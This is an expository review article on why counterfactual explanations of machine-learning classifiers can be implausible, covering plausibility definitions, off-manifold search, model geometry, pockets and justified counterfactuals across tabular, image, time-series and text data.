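# Implausible Synthetic Counterfactual Explanations: Causes, Detection and Effects on Users

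## Counterfactual explanations and the meanings of plausibility

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that a model places in a different class, shown to someone to explain the model's original decision. The standard example is a loan application refused by a bank's software. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and is told that they would have got the loan on £45,000. Wachter and his colleagues hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. Researchers call the steps that would lead to a better decision "recourse".

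The software in the example is a classifier, a model that takes a list of features (income, age, size of loan) and returns a class, here "accept" or "refuse". Every possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is where the predicted class changes. Any counterfactual lies across this boundary from the refused applicant.

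Most methods for finding counterfactuals are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model's outputs from outside. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) contrast them with models that are transparent by design. They note that a post-hoc method can be used with different models but cannot accurately capture how any one of them reaches its decisions. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) had earlier raised another concern in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*: a method that treats the model as a black box has no guarantee of staying faithful to the data behind the model. For example, it may describe an applicant on the other side of the decision boundary who resembles nobody the bank has dealt with.

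### The search for a nearby input

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels in the data. Wachter and colleagues turned this procedure around: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f$ the model's output, $y'$ the output one would like to see and $d$ a measure of distance, their objective is

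$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term is the prediction loss, which measures how far the model's output for the candidate is from the target. The distance term grows as the candidate moves away from the original input. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the distance. In practice, the search finds the best $x'$ for some value of $\lambda$, and if the output is still too far from the target, it raises $\lambda$ and tries again. The search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so in the 2017 paper it starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

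Many later papers put the weight on the distance instead. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) defines the objective as a prediction loss plus $C$ times a penalty for departing from the input. The trade-off is the same, but a large $C$ favours small changes, whereas a large $\lambda$ in the original favours reaching the target.

A good deal depends on $d$. Pounds and years are not comparable, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature $k$ by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of its values from their own median:

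$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

Suppose the MAD of income among a bank's customers is £10,000 and the MAD of age is eight years. A rise of £15,000 in income then adds 1.5 to the distance, and a difference of eight years in age adds 1. An advantage of adding up absolute differences (the $L_1$ norm) is that the closest counterfactual usually leaves most features unchanged. Squared differences tend to spread small changes over all of them. The paper shows this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and score on the admission test (the LSAT). With the scaled $L_1$ distance, the explanation for one student is simply that the model would predict an average grade if the student's LSAT score were 34.0.

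This objective uses the training data only for the MAD scaling, and no term decreases when the candidate resembles an actual applicant. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem when discussing images, where tiny invisible changes can flip a classifier's answer. They remarked that it matters at least as much for the solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the starting point, but their objective covers only closeness.

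### Synthetic counterfactuals and real neighbours

Such a search produces a synthetic counterfactual, which an algorithm builds by perturbing feature values. An older approach instead searches the data for the nearest unlike neighbour, the real case from another class that is closest to the input. Some authors call this a native counterfactual.

In *Instance-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) find the nearest unlike neighbour by measuring the distance from the input to each training case of the other class and keeping the closest case. They demonstrate this by classifying cities' climates as oceanic or Mediterranean from two years of weekly high temperatures. Amsterdam is classified as oceanic. Its nearest neighbour is London, at a distance of 23.2, and its nearest unlike neighbour is Salamanca, at 57.6. The explanation is that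 Amsterdam would have been classified as Mediterranean if it had had Salamanca's temperatures, which were actually recorded.

"Belongs to another class" can refer to a case's label or to the model's prediction. The 2020 procedure uses the labels in the training data. A newer method, CONFETTI, presented in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025), uses the class the model predicts and discards cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A neighbour chosen by its true label might be one that the model misclassifies, and then it does not show the decision flipping. CONFETTI avoids this problem, but its search can find no suitable case, and then it gives no explanation.

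A persistent weakness of using real cases is that the search may return nothing or only a distant case. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that explanations based on nearest unlike neighbours depend too heavily on the dataset containing a suitably close case. They credit the 2017 objective with removing that dependence, though it sometimes proposes invalid data points.

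### Validity, proximity, sparsity, actionability and plausibility

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, still define a counterfactual much as the 2017 paper did, as a perturbed input that stays as close to the original as possible but produces a different output. Researchers have added to this definition a list of properties that a good counterfactual should have.

A counterfactual is valid if the model assigns it the intended class. A single counterfactual is either valid or not, but over a whole dataset, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) reports validity as the share of people for whom the method reaches the desired outcome. Proximity is closeness to the original input, and sparsity means that few features differ. The two are easy to confuse, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates them by treating proximity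 as the extent of the change and sparsity as the number of features changed. Laugel and colleagues use "proximity" for a different quantity, closeness to the training data, which is more safely called "distance to the data".

Actionability means that the person could carry out the change. Sokol and colleagues give ethnicity as an example of a feature nobody can alter and age as one that can only increase. They take plausibility to mean that the counterfactual comes from the data manifold, the usually thin region of input space where real data lie.

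Several formulas put that idea into numbers. *CounterFlow* (2026), a paper on image counterfactuals, adopts a definition from Artelt and Hammer (2020), under which $x'$ is plausible if

$$q_{y'}(x') > \varepsilon,$$

where $q_{y'}$ is the probability density of real inputs of the target class and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Since nobody knows the true density, one has to estimate it. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, fits a density model to the data and reports the log-likelihood of each counterfactual under it. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, use the average distance to the five nearest training cases. All of these measure computational plausibility: likeness to the training data, usually those of the target class, according to a formula.

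The five properties are separate, as an invented applicant shows. She is 45, earns £30,000 and has asked for £9,000 over two years.

- Raise her income to £40,000 and suppose the model still refuses. The change is small, confined to one feature, possible and ordinary, but it is not valid.
- At £95,000 the model accepts. The bank has many such customers and income is free to rise, yet the point lies a long way from her.
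- Small shifts in income, savings, loan size, repayment period and three other features also flip the decision. Each is trivial and she could make them all. There are seven of them, so sparsity fails.
- Make her 37. The bank lends to plenty of people just like her at that age, which is no help, because she cannot become younger.
- Let her ask for the same £9,000 over six months. She need only fill in one box differently, and the model accepts. But no past customer ever borrowed so much for so short a time, so the model is extrapolating and the counterfactual is implausible in the computational sense.

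Sokol and colleagues make a similar point by drawing four counterfactuals for one input. One lies outside the data, and another lies where the two classes overlap. If only the horizontal feature can change, just one of the four is actionable. They also list connectedness, which requires a path from the counterfactual to a known case of its class that doesn't cross the decision boundary.

### Four readings of plausibility in the technical literature

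Actionability and plausibility were easy to tell apart in the applicant example above because it assumed one meaning of plausibility, but the literature has not settled on one. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 counterfactual methods, few of which had been tested with users, and found that nearly all researchers claimed to produce plausible explanations but meant different things by the term. Some consider a counterfactual plausible if it is close to the input and the decision boundary. Others require it to use the right features, meaning those that a person can change or that causally affect the outcome. Still others require it to fit the distribution of the data, or to be derived from real cases in the training set.

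A formula from Kuhl and colleagues helps to line these readings up. They add a constraint to the basic objective:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+C\cdot\theta(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in\mathcal{P},$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\theta$ the penalty for departing from the input, and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of all plausible inputs. The whole disagreement is about $\mathcal{P}$. Someone who equates plausibility with nearness needs no constraint, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the entire input space. If plausibility means the right features, $\mathcal{P}$ contains the inputs that differ from the original only in permitted ways, so that it changes from person to person. Fidelity to the distribution makes $\mathcal{P}$ the region where density exceeds a threshold. The demand for real cases, in its strictest form, shrinks $\mathcal{P}$ to the training set itself, which is the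 version that Kuhl and colleagues used in their own experiment.

Papers do not always use "plausibility" in a single sense. *GradCFA* (2026) uses it for both fidelity to the data and actionability. It scores plausibility by distance to the nearest real cases, and under the heading of real-world plausibility it also lets users forbid certain changes, such as a decrease in age. *Unifying VXAI* lists minimal change as a test of both plausibility and parsimony, so the oldest reading of plausibility is still in use.

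Reading plausibility as closeness to the input also faces the most objections. Keane and colleagues object that no one had shown plausible counterfactuals to be more similar to the input, that no one could say how close is close enough, and that papers use different distance measures without evidence that any of them matches human judgement. When Delaney and colleagues asked people in 2022 to create their own counterfactuals for misclassified images, participants made larger edits than necessary, which brought the image nearer to a typical member of the other class. This result could justify treating typicality as a separate reading of plausibility, as the 2022 paper does, since a point just across the decision boundary is seldom typical of any class.

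The distributional reading has a different problem, circularity, which Keane and colleagues mention and set aside. A designer builds a generator that stays within the distribution, confirms that its outputs are within it, and reports that they are plausible. The measurement is sound, but it does not show whether a person would find the outputs believable.

### Psychological plausibility

Psychological plausibility is how believable or easy to imagine a person finds the counterfactual. Kuhl and colleagues review several accounts of it. Kahneman and Tversky treat a hypothetical event as plausible if it is easy to imagine. The philosopher David Lewis considers worlds that differ minimally from the actual one, and later experiments found that people judge a counterfactual event more plausible the more it resembles what happened. Other psychologists equate plausibility with likelihood, and Connell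 and Keane relate it to how well the event fits prior knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much plausibility depends on similarity. Delaney and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that psychologists have not commonly equated the two, and Keane and colleagues hold that plausibility depends far more on what the person knows about the domain. Both sides may be partly right, because perceived similarity differs from distance in a feature space. A loan applicant may think that a new job is a large change and a new postcode a small one, while the distance formula scores them the other way round.

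So far there is little evidence that the computed scores match people's judgments. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals, drawn from datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, for plausibility and four other qualities, including how understandable and satisfying they were. The researchers compared the ratings with seven standard metrics. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the average rating's correlations with distance to the data, proximity and sparsity were all below 0.1 in absolute value. The only significant correlation (0.307) was with a "trust score", which compares a counterfactual's distance to cases of its own class with its distance to cases of the nearest other class.

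This result has limitations. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects. All the counterfactuals came from one method designed to stay near the data, so participants may have seen few that were far from it. The five ratings were also so strongly correlated that a single component accounted for 74% of their variation, so participants may have been mostly reporting whether they liked the explanation. Even so, a correlation this close to zero would be surprising if distance to the data were a good proxy for believability.

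### Hard cases

The differences between the readings show best on examples where they give different answers.

| Case | Near the input? | Right features? | Fits the distribution? | Real case? | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An income below zero | Possibly | Yes | No | No | No |
| A house with 2.312 rooms | Yes | Yes | Depends on the formula | No | No |
| A real signal at distance 38.29 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
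| A synthetic signal at distance 3.88 | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Doubtful |
| A rare but real person | Possibly | Possibly | Often not | Yes | Depends who is asked |

Laugel and colleagues give the example of a bank telling a customer that they would get credit if their income were negative. Searches do return impossible values like this. In their law-school experiment, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would lower a student's predicted result to the average. The student had a grade average of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48.0 and a predicted result well above the mean. With a plain squared distance, the search changed the student's race to 0.9, although race in the dataset is either 0 or 1. When they restricted race to whole values, the search returned a grade average of −1.6. Dividing each feature's term by that feature's spread brought the grade average back to 3.5. For a second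 model, which predicts diabetes, they limited every variable to its range in the training data.

A range check is enough to catch this kind of fault if someone knows what the column means. For example, a negative value is plausible if the column records a sole trader's profit, since sole traders can make a loss.

The house with 2.312 rooms, from Keane and colleagues, is impossible because rooms come in whole numbers, but it passes the range check. It is very close to the two-room house whose price the model predicted, and the number of rooms is a reasonable feature to change. Measuring distance to the data doesn't expose the problem either, because if the dataset is full of two-room houses, the nearest may be only 0.312 rooms away. A smooth density estimate can miss it for the same reason. Rounding gives a possible number of rooms, but rounding down restores the original house and prediction,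 and rounding up makes a bigger change than the one the search found.

Keane and colleagues print the two signals side by side as counterfactuals for one recording. They caption it as an EEG, a recording of brain activity, but the 2020 paper they credit labels what appears to be the same comparison ECG200, a set of heart recordings. The argument is the same either way. The real counterfactual, a nearest unlike neighbour, lies at an $L_1$ distance of 38.29. A synthetic one, made with the 2017 objective, lies at 3.88, about a tenth as far, and alters much less of the signal. But it contains a spike that no real recording would have, and an outlier detector places it outside the distribution.

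A curve with a glaring spike can count as close to the input because the $L_1$ norm adds up the differences at every time point, and a tall spike a few points wide adds less to the total than a slight shift along the whole curve. In their experiments, Delaney and colleagues found that the ranking reverses under the $L_\infty$ norm, which takes the largest single deviation instead of the sum. The synthetic counterfactuals were then consistently farther from the input than the real neighbours. They concluded that closeness to the input is a poor guide to plausibility. Keane and colleagues expect that users would find neither the spiked curve nor the real signal plausible. The real signal differs from the input almost everywhere, and a reader cannot tell which of the differences matter.

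A plausibility test may also reject a real person. Suppose a bank has just turned down a man of 77 who wants a loan to start a business, and its records include a woman of 79 who borrowed for a similar business last year and repaid the loan. She is his nearest unlike neighbour and probably the most informative comparison the bank could offer him, but there are almost no customers like her. *Fair Recourse for All* counts a counterfactual as plausible only if its feature values are not outliers, and scores this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, usually badly when the input is unlike its training data. Such a test could well reject her, as could a density threshold. Lowering the threshold until she passes may also let in synthetic points that are just as rare but correspond to nobody, because density measures how common something is, and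 impossible and unusual people are both uncommon. Even the bank's records are not conclusive evidence that a customer like her exists, since an odd entry may be a typing error.

"Implausible" covers several faults. A counterfactual may contain a value that the feature cannot take, combine possible values in a way that the data do not support, or require a change that the person cannot make. It may be real but too far from the input to explain anything, or it may satisfy every formula and still strike the reader as absurd. These faults need different remedies. Capping values at the observed range removes the negative income but not the fractional room, and a whole-number rule does not remove the spike. A filter strict enough to catch the spike may also reject the 79-year-old. A claim that a method produces plausible or implausible counterfactuals means little unless its author states which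 fault the test can detect.

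## Why the search for a small change leaves the data

The searches that produced the negative grade average and the spiked heart recording worked correctly. The standard objective has no term for similarity to real cases, so its best solution can be a point that is very improbable for the target class, as *CounterFlow* notes.

The search can leave the data because its objective has no term to keep it there. This omission matters because the nearest point across the decision boundary is often unlike the real data. Both the distance measure and the model contribute to this.

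### Two features that rise together

Suppose a bank records income and monthly spending, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so customers who earn more usually spend more. An average customer is at (0, 0). The move (1, 1) raises both features by one standard deviation, while (1, −1) raises income and lowers spending by the same amount. Both moves have a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The MAD-scaled distance from the 2017 paper is also the same for both moves, because it scales each feature separately.

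The Mahalanobis distance can. It measures a move $\delta$ against the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data:

$$d_M(\delta)=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For these two moves, the Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ is the length of the move divided by the standard deviation of the data in the same direction. The variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), so the distances are $\sqrt{2/1.9}\approx 1.03$ and $\sqrt{2/0.1}\approx 4.47$. If the two features are jointly normal, the chance that a random customer lies at least that far from the mean is $e^{-d_M^2/2}$. This is about 59% for (1, 1) and 0.005% for (1, −1), or about one customer in 22,000.

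Suppose the bank's model accepts anyone whose standardised income exceeds their standardised spending by at least 2. A lender has good reason to consider this difference. For an average customer it is zero. The move (1, 1) leaves it at zero, and the shortest move that changes the decision is (1, −1). The search therefore returns a high earner who spends little, and the bank has hardly any such customers.

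Here the search leaves the data because the model's boundary lies far out in a direction in which the data hardly vary, not because of the distance measure. Among real customers the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so every point this model accepts has a Mahalanobis distance of at least 4.47, and a search that used that distance would return the same point. If the threshold were 0.5, the search would move in the same direction but stop at (0.25, −0.25), at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.12. More than half of all customers are at least that unusual.

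When a model uses only income and accepts anyone above 1, the choice of distance causes the problem. A Euclidean search returns (1, 0), a customer whose income has risen with no change in spending. This point has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.29, and about 7% of customers are at least that far out. The point (1, 0.9) flips the same decision with a slightly longer move (1.35), and its Mahalanobis distance is 1.00, which 61% of customers equal or exceed. The search does not return this point because changing spending increases the Euclidean distance without affecting the model's output.

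### Sampling from a ball around the input

What does a distance-based search assume about where counterfactuals come from? Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, worked this out for a linear regression with normally distributed errors and a squared Euclidean distance. In that setting the objective is the negative logarithm of a probability, up to a constant, and the probability factors into three parts:

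$$p(x'\mid x,y')\;\propto\;p(y'\mid x')\;p(x'\mid x)\;p(x).$$

The factor $p(y'\mid x')$ corresponds to the prediction loss. The distance term corresponds to $p(x'\mid x)$, a normal distribution centred on the input and equally wide in every direction. The last factor, $p(x)$, is the probability of the original input under the data. It is the only factor that represents the data distribution, but because the input is fixed, it is a constant and doesn't affect which counterfactual is chosen. The method therefore treats counterfactuals as draws from the normal distribution around the input, weighted towards the desired output, and returns the most probable one.

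Williams and his colleagues plotted distributions of counterfactuals and found that, under common settings, the whole distribution can lie where the data have almost no probability. When they removed all emphasis on the desired output, the distribution centred on the input, but its tails still reached into empty regions.

The derivation is exact only for a linear model and squared distance. With an $L_1$ distance the ball becomes a diamond, but the diamond's shape is also unaffected by correlations between features, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of norm.

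The same paper tests how much the choice of distance matters. The researchers ran the 2017 search on four tabular datasets, first with its original distance and then with one that uses the covariance of the data. They recorded what share of the five observed cases nearest to each counterfactual had the desired label. The share rose from 6% to 12% on the Adult dataset, which concerns income in the US census, from 18% to 42% on Rice, from 11% to 19% on a home-equity credit dataset and from 29% to 34% on another credit dataset. Because it rose on all four, ignoring dependence between features is part of the problem. But most neighbours still had the wrong label in every case. Some of this is unavoidable, because a search that stops just past the boundary will often end up among cases of the original class.

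### What training leaves undetermined

With a correlation of 0.9, customers lie in a narrow band. In images, thousands of pixels depend on one another, and the band becomes so thin that researchers describe it as a surface. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near such a surface, which has far fewer dimensions than the input space. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) gives two reasons to believe this about images. Small changes in contrast or brightness connect each image to others very like it, and randomly drawn pixels almost never form a meaningful image.

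The same paper calls the hypothesis controversial, and estimates of the number of dimensions vary widely. For MNIST images of the handwritten digit 1, which have 784 pixels each, the accepted estimate is between 8 and 11 dimensions, but the estimators in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) return values from 7.9 to 84.7. The data may also not lie on a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces, roughly one per class, and that in most of these datasets the pieces differ in dimension. If so, a path from one class to another may have to cross a gap that contains no data.

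Training adjusts a classifier only at points where there are data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a consequence of this in a simplified setting, where only the first layer of a two-layer neural network is trained and the data are assumed to lie exactly on a flat subspace.

A network's weights start as random numbers. Each training step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. All of those inputs lie in the subspace, so every change does too. The part of the weights that points out of the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training goes on. It has no effect on the output for inputs in the subspace, but it does affect the output once an input leaves it.

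Melamed and her colleagues put a lower bound on this leftover sensitivity. Let the input have $d$ dimensions, $\ell$ of them perpendicular to the data, and let $k$ of the network's $m$ neurons be active at the point $x_0$. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that points away from the data has length

$$\left\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x}\right\|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

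If half the neurons are active and nine-tenths of the dimensions contain no data, the bound is 0.47 for a network of any size. The bound grows as the data occupy fewer dimensions. A further theorem, which requires $\ell$ to be large relative to the number of neurons, shows that a small step perpendicular to the subspace flips the predicted class.

Real data are not flat, and modern networks have many more layers, but the assumption is not absurd. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. For MNIST the figure is 153 out of 784. In experiments, smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, made networks more robust in the empty directions, as one would expect if the leftover weights are responsible. The experiments also suggest that this extends to deeper networks. *Explaining high-dimensional text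 classifiers* (2023) applies the analysis to text but points out that nobody can calculate $\ell$ exactly for a real dataset.

High accuracy does not prevent a small change from leaving the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes that changing a model's gradients in directions that point off the data manifold does not change its predictions on natural data. Two models could therefore make the same prediction for every real applicant but produce different counterfactuals for one of them. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proves a related result by constructing a classification problem on which a network reaches 100% test accuracy even though its gradient is perpendicular to the data manifold for half of the observations.

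### The shortest route across the boundary

Close to the input, a small step $\delta$ changes the model's score by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. The shortest step that raises the score by an amount $c$ is

$$\delta=\frac{c\,g}{\|g\|^2},$$

which runs parallel to the gradient. Split $g$ into a part along the data manifold and a part $g_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The share of the step's squared length that leaves the manifold is then $\|g_\perp\|^2/\|g\|^2$. If the gradient pointed in a random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the manifold had 20, on average less than 1% of the squared length would run along the manifold. Training does shape the part along the data, so a real gradient is not random, but the part that points away has far more dimensions to occupy.

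Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use this account to explain what happens when one searches for image counterfactuals by gradient ascent. The procedure repeats the step

$$x^{(i+1)}=x^{(i)}+\eta\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)$$

until the model's confidence in the target class $t$ passes a threshold. Each step heads straight for the decision boundary, and this direction is very probably also perpendicular to the manifold. In their example, a classifier looks at a photograph of a person who is not blond. Gradient ascent soon produces an image that the classifier confidently labels blond, but the hair has not changed colour. The difference from the original looks like unstructured noise.

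Pixel distance makes this worse by exaggerating the size of natural changes. Dombrowski and her colleagues point out that a slight rotation of a handwritten digit alters many pixels by a lot, though anyone would consider it a tiny change. A search that minimizes pixel distance will add faint noise instead of rotating the digit. Their measurements support this explanation. In pixel space, the noisy images were no farther from the training images than untouched photographs were, but they were farther away in the coordinates of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. This evidence depends on the quality of the generative model, which is also the basis of the remedy they propose.

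Recent measurements show that the nearest boundary point is unlikely to be a natural image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy, one measure put the dimension of this set at about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of the class. Another measure put it at 500 or more, compared with about 20. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes close to every possible input, so an image of a dog is very near the "cat" set, but almost nothing in that set is a picture of a cat.

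The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect how the researchers sampled the region. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident, so the samples were spread over every dimension from the start. But the fact that this worked from random starting points is evidence that confident regions are close to everywhere.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from real photographs instead. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they found the direction in which the decision boundary was closest, then the closest direction perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For a normally trained network, the changes that flipped the class were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. The boundary was usually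 also close along random mixtures of these directions.

Together, the two papers suggest that the search can easily find a short route that leaves the manifold. If natural images have about 20 dimensions, at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions can run along the manifold at any point, so at least 30 of the 50 short routes must leave it, at least in part.

Part of the problem, then, comes from the model, so changing the model should help. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows theoretically that a network's gradients align with the data manifold exactly when the network is robust to changes that point off it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) tests this approach in practice by using counterfactuals during training. This reduced an implausibility score by about 6% on MNIST, about 10% on three real tabular datasets and almost 60% on a dataset called Circ, but made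 no significant difference on two other tabular datasets. The gains on real data are modest, so better training removes only some of the problem.

### Pockets inside the data

Unsupported counterfactuals can lie near the training data as well as far from it. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers trained on a two-dimensional version of the iris dataset of flower measurements, both with a test accuracy of 0.78. The support vector classifier assigned a class to a whole corner of the plane far from any training data. The random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) left a small square of one class inside a region of another. On a different toy dataset, a forest with 98% accuracy had a similar pocket of one class that contained no training cases of that class.

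A pocket is a region that a model creates by overfitting to accidents in its training data. Many real cases can surround it, all of the original class, so a counterfactual inside it may well pass a check that it lies in a dense part of the dataset. But the pocket lacks support from real cases of the class the model assigns to it. Searches for the nearest change tend to land in pockets because a pocket can be much closer to the input than the main region of the target class. The next section covers Laugel and colleagues' test for pockets and the rates at which they found them.

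The empty corner and the lending model that required an income-spending gap of 2 are both cases of extrapolation, in which the classifier must assign a class where it has no examples. Ignored dependence is different because it can occur without any defect in the model. The income-only model was a single threshold with data on both sides, yet the search returned (1, 0) rather than (1, 0.9).

Different causes need different repairs. A covariance-aware distance would have fixed the income-only case but would not help with a threshold that nobody reaches. Smoothing the model can remove a pocket without changing how the search treats correlated features. In images, the causes usually occur together, because pixel distance ignores the dependence between pixels and the model's gradient is unreliable away from the data.

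### Tables, images, time series and text

Each column in a table has a meaning, so a reader can often identify what is wrong with a counterfactual. Software commonly encodes a category such as occupation as a set of columns, one per occupation, each containing zero or one. A search that treats these as ordinary numbers can return a person with no occupation, or with all of them. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) describes an earlier method that checks for coherence with the data's structure but catches only this error. Dependence between columns is harder to enforce. Williams and colleagues give the example of a credit score, which nobody can change directly because it changes only when other things do.

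In a study that used counterfactuals from the Adult dataset, one participant objected to a suggestion of 99 working hours a week. Another doubted that a job in tech support needed a doctorate. The doctorate suggestion came from FACE, a method that picks its counterfactuals from observed cases, so this odd combination came from the data rather than from a search outside it.

Any single pixel value in an image is possible, so an implausible image can be recognised only by how its pixel values combine. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, Williams and colleagues searched for the change that would turn a bag into a T-shirt. The Euclidean search produced a noisy outline of sleeves, yet the classifier was 99% certain that the result was a T-shirt. The covariance-aware distance produced clear sleeves. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion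 Models* (2026), the noisy version fails as an explanation because it doesn't highlight the features that would have to change.

In a time series, a change at one moment usually requires changes at later ones. Schlegel and Seidl describe two ways a search can violate this dependence. The 2017 objective often spreads small changes over many time steps, which makes the whole curve slightly rough. Changing a single step can create a jump that violates physical laws. The usual distances don't help distinguish such changes, because shifting one segment can give the same $L_2$ distance from the original as adding high-frequency noise throughout.

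In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026) measured the conflict between staying near the input and resembling the target class. They compared their own method, which pulls the counterfactual towards real series of the target class, with M-CELS, which makes sparse edits using values from the nearest unlike neighbour. They measured resemblance with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance between the shapes of two series that allows for stretching in time.

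| Dataset and method | Valid | $L_1$ distance from input | DTW distance to target class | Passed by outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoLeadECG, M-CELS | 97% | 0.245 | 0.302 | 88% |
| TwoLeadECG, Kostrzewa and colleagues | 100% | 1.446 | 0.016 | 100% |
| Coffee, M-CELS | 100% | 0.527 | 0.423 | 64% |
| Coffee, Kostrzewa and colleagues | 100% | 5.979 | 0.064 | 100% |

On Coffee, M-CELS stays about eleven times closer to the input but ends up more than six times farther from the target class. Every value it inserts comes from a real series, but splicing those values into another series can still produce a curve unlike either. The DTW column favours the new method, which minimises almost the same quantity, so the outlier detector is a fairer test, though Coffee contains only 56 series. These two datasets also give the clearest comparison, because on most of the other six M-CELS changed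 the prediction in fewer than half of the cases, and a small distance means little when the prediction doesn't change.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so methods insert, delete or replace them, and the result can stop being natural language. Adding a random word might turn "she applied for a loan" into "she applied for a purple loan". If the model's answer changes, it is hard to know whether the colour or the strangeness of the phrase caused it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests of language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, arguing that random insertions and unconstrained rewrites by a language model often produce irrelevant text or drift away from natural data. When they applied one published method to written descriptions of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent cases, a problem that can occur even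 when the text reads well. For their own test, they used real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

The manifold hypothesis is also less well supported for text. Language models represent each token, a word or piece of a word, as a point in a high-dimensional space. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether these points lie on a smooth surface and rejected this for many tokens in several models, including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. "Off the manifold" is therefore a loose description of an implausible text counterfactual. The purple loan is implausible because people don't write that way, and this is true regardless of the shape of the embeddings.

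## Unjustified counterfactuals: when no training case supports the explanation

A counterfactual can lie in a pocket where the model assigns a class that no real case there has. Measuring distance to the data can miss this problem, so Laugel and colleagues proposed a different requirement in 2019. They call a counterfactual justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class and the model predicts that class all along the path.

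### A path back to a training case

Let $f$ be a classifier trained on a dataset $X$, and let $e$ be a counterfactual. A training case $a$ in $X$ justifies $e$ if the model classifies $a$ correctly, $f(a)=f(e)$, and there is a continuous path $h$ through the input space with

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for every } t\in[0,1].$$

The path between a counterfactual and a training case may bend and may pass through regions that contain no data. A training case that the model misclassifies cannot justify a counterfactual.

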